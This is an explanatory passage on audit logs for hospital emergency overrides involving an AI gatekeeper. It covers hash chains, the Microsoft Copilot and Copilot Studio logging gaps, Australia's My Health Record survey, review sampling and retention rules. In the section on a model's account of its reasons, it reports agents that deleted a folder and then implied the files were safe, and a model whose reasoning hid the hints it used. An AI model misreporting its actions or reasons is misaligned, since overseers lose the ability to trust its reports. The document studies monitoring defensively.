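Each override record needs separate fields for the claimed and verified identities, because otherwise reviewers can mistake an impostor's claim for a verified identity. The hospital should also record orders that fail verification, since three failed attempts in the director's name may be the only warning before one succeeds.

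NIST's catalogue requires less: each record must establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved. A hospital that recorded only this could tell that the director's account had exported the file, but not whether she had proved her identity with a hardware key or a texted code. NIST lets organisations add fields, and gives as examples the access rules that the system applied and the individual behind a shared account.

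The system should log the order before acting on it and log the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, staff can see from the unfinished entry that they need to check whether the file left the hospital. The clocks also have to agree. If the approval service's clock is three minutes fast, an approval given two minutes before the export will appear to have come after it.

The trail can also expose the information the gatekeeper protects. If the gatekeeper's input included a patient's locked address, a copy of that input does too. The hospital can keep such inputs in a more restricted store and put only a reference in the main log. Similarly, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft's audit log describes each use of the Copilot assistant but leaves out what the user typed, which a reviewer has to get from another tool.

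NIST requires an alert when logging fails and lets the organisation decide what happens next, from overwriting the oldest records to shutting the system down. The hospital could refuse exports until logging works again, but still let clinicians read allergy lists, with each access noted on paper.

### A model's account of its reasons

An AI gatekeeper can write "I allowed this because the director's key was valid" even if it never received the result of the key check. A model's report can be wrong even about its own actions. In Leong's experiments, agents often chose to delete a folder and then implied that the files inside it were safe.

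Reports of reasons are harder to check than reports of actions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model dates from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a reviewer can't tell from an explanation alone whether it leaves out the reason that mattered.

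A better test is to rerun the decision with only the caller's claimed status changed, as the hospital would when testing how its assistant responds to claims of authority. The reviewer needs to run each version several times, because a model's answers vary. She also needs the exact input and the same version of the model, so the log entry has to record both. The model's explanation is still worth keeping as a lead if the log labels it as the model's own statement.

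### Chaining the entries with hashes

A person who misuses an override may try to change the log afterwards. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find another text with the same value. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h(*i*) = H(h(*i* − 1), entry(*i*))

A toy function can show how the chain works. Let a number stand for the text of each entry. To compute a hash, multiply the previous hash by 3, add the entry's number and keep the last two digits. The starting value, h(0), is 0.

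| Entry | Number | Stored hash | Recomputed after entry 2 changes to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The director orders an export | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. The duty manager approves it | 45 | 3 × 12 + 45 = 81 | 3 × 12 + 46 = 82 |
| 3. The record system sends the file | 30 | 3 × 81 + 30 = 273, so 73 | 3 × 82 + 30 = 276, so 76 |

Suppose someone alters the second entry to name a different approver, which changes its number from 45 to 46. A reviewer who recomputes the hash gets 82, but the log contains 81. If the culprit replaces 81 with 82, the third hash no longer matches, so she has to recompute that hash and every one after it.

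With full control of the log, she can do this in a moment, and the rewritten chain will be consistent. The hospital therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere she can't reach. If the outside copy is 73 and the log now ends in 76, someone has changed the log.

Deleting the last entries is easier still. If she removes the third entry, the first two still have the correct hashes, 12 and 81, and nothing in the shorter chain shows that a third existed. Only an outside copy of the latest hash, ideally with the number of entries, reveals the deletion. The copy must also be recent. A hospital with 3,000 overrides a month has about four an hour, so if it copies the hash hourly, someone could remove about four entries before the next copy. For exports, the monitor could send the new hash outside before it releases the file.

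The toy function is too weak for real use because replacing 45 with 145 would leave every hash unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

NIST suggests signing the hashes. An intruder who lacks the private key then can't rewrite the chain, but can still delete entries from the end, because the signatures on earlier entries stay valid. NIST's other options include write-once media and storage on a physically separate machine.

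A hash chain protects entries only after the system has written them. It can't show that an entry was true, or that the system recorded everything it did.

### The files missing from Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise an organisation's documents. When it reads a file for someone, the audit log is supposed to name the file. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, published by the security-training company Pistachio, describes how Pistachio employee Zack Korman discovered on 4 July 2025 that the log sometimes left out the file's name.

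When Copilot summarised a file without linking to it, the file was missing from the log. A user could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by chance, and Korman found it while testing a product that relied on the log. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) points out that Copilot can open only files that the signed-in user may open. The access permissions therefore still worked, but an employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot without those files appearing in the log.

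Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, and within a week Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him it would release the full fix on the 17th and he could publish the day after. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and did not issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a software vulnerability. It explained that customers would get the fix automatically and didn't have to do anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Microsoft's side of the exchange comes from Pistachio, which quotes some of the replies.

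Microsoft's reasoning applies to the repair but not to the old entries. A company that used the log in a lawsuit or a privacy investigation needs to know that an entry from before 18 August may leave out a file. The gap may also have lasted a long time, since the security researcher Michael Bargury had described it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, almost a year before Korman's report, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

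The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident and treats the incomplete logs as a harm in themselves. None of these accounts identifies anyone who used the gap to steal documents, but an incomplete log is poor evidence that nobody did. Hash-chaining the log would not have helped, because it would have preserved the incomplete entries.

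After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros asked Copilot for a summary without a link, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. The original pattern suggests the log depended on what Copilot put in its answer, although Microsoft didn't explain the cause in its replies to Korman. The hospital can avoid this by having the record system write an entry whenever it opens a file, whatever the assistant tells the caller.

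One successful test doesn't show that logging will keep working. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examines Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's customers use to build their own AI agents. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found four kinds of administrative change that did not appear in the log, although Microsoft had stated in its documentation that they would. One removed an agent's login requirement, and another turned off the recording of its conversations. Someone could have made both changes and then questioned the agent anonymously, leaving no record of the changes or the conversation.

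Microsoft fixed the logging, and in October Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change appeared in the logs. In November, the two just described were missing again. In March 2026, those two still appeared only some of the time in Datadog's tests, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

The hospital should therefore make a harmless test override of each kind every week and check that a complete entry appears. It can also compare two independent counts. If the monitor marked 400 single-use tokens as used in a month and the log has entries for only 396, four entries are missing.

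### Emergency access to My Health Record

Australia's My Health Record system holds online summaries of patients' health information. A patient can restrict access with a code, but a health care provider can override the restriction in an emergency. The law allows this when it is necessary to lessen a serious threat to someone and getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. It also allows an override when there is a serious threat to public health or safety. Every override sends a notice to the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system.

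The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, examined how well providers supervised this override. For *My Health Record Emergency Access*, published in June 2024, it selected 150 general practice clinics and 150 pharmacies that had used emergency access in 2022, according to the agency's logs. It surveyed them about their use and compared their answers with the logs. Of the 300 providers, 272 answered at least part of the survey.

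| Finding | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Said that nobody there had used emergency access in 2022 | 65% |
| Gave the correct number of uses | 17% |
| Make a record each time someone uses it | 28% |
| Review the system's access logs | Under 13% |
| Have no measures to prevent or detect misuse | About 13% |

Nearly all the records that providers did keep were incomplete. Even among the 89 providers whose policy covered keeping records of emergency access, almost half didn't keep any. Sixteen had identified possible or actual misuse, but only six of those said they had told the agency, which the law requires.

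It is less clear how much of the access was improper. OAIC reports that over 63% of those who answered the question about reasons chose none that fits the emergency rule. But that figure appears to include the more than a third who were unsure why staff had used the override or unaware that they had. Many others said that the patient had consented, which may make the access lawful but not an emergency. Only 5% gave no lawful reason. The people who filled in the survey often didn't know what colleagues had done, so their answers can't establish what happened in each case.

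The survey is much stronger evidence about supervision, because OAIC could check the answers against a central log that the clinics and pharmacies didn't control. Without it, a clinic that kept no records would have looked the same as one that never used the override.

OAIC recommended training all staff before they use the system and reviewing access logs regularly. Reviewers should find out who used emergency access and ask them why. OAIC also suggested that staff record by hand the time, the patient, the threat and why they could not obtain consent, and that these records be checked against the automatic log. Using both is sensible because the log shows that an access happened and the handwritten record gives the reason. The survey prompted some providers to review their own use of emergency access, and they found instances that may have been improper.

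### How many entries a reviewer can read

Suppose the hospital's staff make 3,000 overrides a month, of which 15 are improper. A reviewer reads a random 5%, or 150 entries. At five minutes each, this takes 12.5 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 3,000. Assume she recognises every improper override she reads.

Any given improper override has a 5% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 15 is about

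1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%.

On average she finds 0.75 of the 15. The hospital has a slightly better than even chance of learning there is a problem, but each person who misuses an override has a 95% chance of going unnoticed that month. Someone who misused one every month for a year would have a 54% chance of never being caught (0.95¹²).

Learning that misuse exists takes a much smaller sample than finding most of it. Reading 543 entries, about 18% of the total, would raise her chance of finding at least one of the 15 cases of misuse to 95%. To have the same chance of finding any particular case, she would have to read 2,850 entries, or 95% of them.

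Finding no improper overrides in a random sample is also weak reassurance. If 2% of overrides, or 60 a month, were improper, a random sample of 150 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Random sampling is most useful for estimating how common misuse is over many months. To find individual cases, the reviewer has to choose which overrides to read instead of picking them at random.

### Risk-based selection and automated triage

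Risk-based selection uses human-written rules, which might flag overrides involving a patient who is a colleague, a neighbour or a public figure, or overrides by someone with no appointment or order connecting her to the patient. Suppose the rules flag 300 of the 3,000 entries, including 9 of the 15 improper ones. If the reviewer reads half of the flagged entries, she will find 4.5 improper overrides on average, six times as many as in a random sample of the same size from all the entries.

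In automated triage, a statistical model scores every entry and the reviewer reads those with the highest scores. Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Using Statistical and Machine Learning to Help Institutions Detect Suspicious Access to Electronic Health Records*. They trained two models on 1,291 accesses that privacy officers had labelled as suspicious or appropriate. The models then flagged 76% and 79% of 58 accesses that separate investigations had found improper, while a simpler baseline method flagged none.

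All 58 accesses in that test were improper, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. Suppose a model flagged 79% of improper overrides and 5% of proper ones. It would flag about 12 of the 15 improper overrides and about 149 of the 2,985 proper ones.

| Method | Entries read | Improper overrides found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 150 | 0.75 |
| Hand-written rules | 150 of 300 flagged | 4.5 |
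| Statistical model | All 161 flagged | 12 |

The last two rows depend on assumed error rates, and the model's advantage may be smaller in practice. Investigators had already found the 58 accesses by other means, so unsuspected cases may look different. Even in this favourable example, more than nine out of ten flags are false alarms, so the hospital should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, not as evidence against anyone.

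Another approach is to remove accesses that have an obvious explanation from review. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Fabbri and LeFevre could explain over 94% of the accesses in a log from the University of Michigan Health System, using evidence such as an appointment between the doctor and the patient. This approach would probably remove a smaller share of overrides, since staff often need an override because the system has no record of their connection with the patient. An explained access can also be improper, for example if a nurse who is treating her neighbour reads old psychiatric notes that have nothing to do with his care.

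In Porto, an automatic check of this kind could have shown whether the doctors who typed that they had ordered the test had actually done so. An unchecked reason is of little use to a triage program. Ferreira and colleagues observe that "urgency", the most common reason in Porto, means little by itself, because some urgent cases are much more urgent than others. They also note that hospitals rarely use such logs unless they need to investigate a serious breach.

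Reviewing only the people who override most often is quick, because there are few of them to question, but it will miss someone who overrides the controls only to snoop on one neighbour.

The hospital should combine the methods. The reviewer could read 120 flagged entries and 30 random ones from the rest. She would find fewer improper overrides this month than by reading only flagged entries, but over a year the 360 random ones could reveal a kind of misuse that the rules or the model keep missing. With random selection, staff who know the rules also can't be sure of avoiding review. The program that selects entries should be separate from the AI gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper that accepted a false claim may accept it again when it reviews its own decision.

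### Logging and retention rules

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the purposes of these logs, and NIST's catalogue is more specific about how to protect and review them:

| | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | NIST's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | Events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system | Type, time, place, source, outcome and identities |
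| How long to keep it | At least six months | A period the organisation sets |
| Review | Logs must support monitoring of the system's operation | At intervals the organisation sets, with findings reported |
| Protection | Not covered in Article 12 | Against unauthorised access, change and deletion |

Article 26(6) sets the six-month minimum and, as the appliedAI Institute explains, requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose. Other laws may require a longer period.

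Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This would let a reviewer investigate a wrong match, but not a missed one, because the minimum doesn't include input that matched nobody. The hospital's voice check falls outside this category, but logging rejections would still be wise because a rejected doctor may complain.

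These duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them along with the Act's rules on human oversight.

NIST also requires organisations to log the use of privileged functions and to explain why the events they record are enough for a later investigation. Its entry for audited override, AC-3(10), depends on this logging. But NIST leaves the review interval and retention period blank for the organisation to fill in, so a hospital could review its log once a year and still complete the entry.

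Six months is probably too short a time to keep override logs. OAIC's survey asked about the whole of 2022 and closed in August 2023. By then, a clinic that deleted its logs after six months would have had no 2022 records to check its answers against. The patterns among the heaviest users in Porto became clear only over several years. A stolen log can do more harm if it covers a longer period, so the hospital could keep the main entries for several years and delete the sensitive inputs sooner, unless a case is still open.

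### When the reviewer works for the person under review

Hospital S. João in Porto reports overrides to each user's superior. This works for a junior doctor but not for the medical director, whose overrides might go to a privacy officer she appointed and can dismiss. The officer may hesitate to question her or accept an explanation he would reject from anyone else. The duty manager who approved her export may have been in the same position, in which case neither check was independent.

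NIST addresses part of this problem through separation of duties. It says that people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions, and warns that privileged users who are subject to audit could interfere with it or alter the records. A hospital can give these users read-only access to the log, or require two people to approve any deletion. These measures protect the records but don't help a reviewer who is afraid to act on them.

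The hospital can reduce that pressure by sending the director's overrides to someone whose pay, promotion and contract she doesn't control, such as an internal auditor who reports to the board. NIST allows another organisation to carry out the review if the hospital cannot, and two hospitals could review each other's most senior staff. An outside reviewer knows less about the patients and the wards, so he may need a doctor from outside the director's department to judge whether an override was medically necessary.

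The system should select the director's overrides for review automatically, perhaps all of them if there are only a few each month, so that no subordinate has to decide to investigate her. It should send her the same questions it sends everyone else, with a deadline, and pass the case to the board if she doesn't answer. She should be able to add facts to the file but not close the case or change who handles it.

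The board may have its own reasons to avoid an awkward finding. Vanderbilt, for example, did not report its fatal drug error to the state. In Australia, the regulator could find unreported overrides because every emergency access also triggered a notice to an agency outside the clinic. A hospital could do something similar by sending its override counts and the latest hash of its log to an outside body, which could then tell if anyone in the hospital later removed entries.
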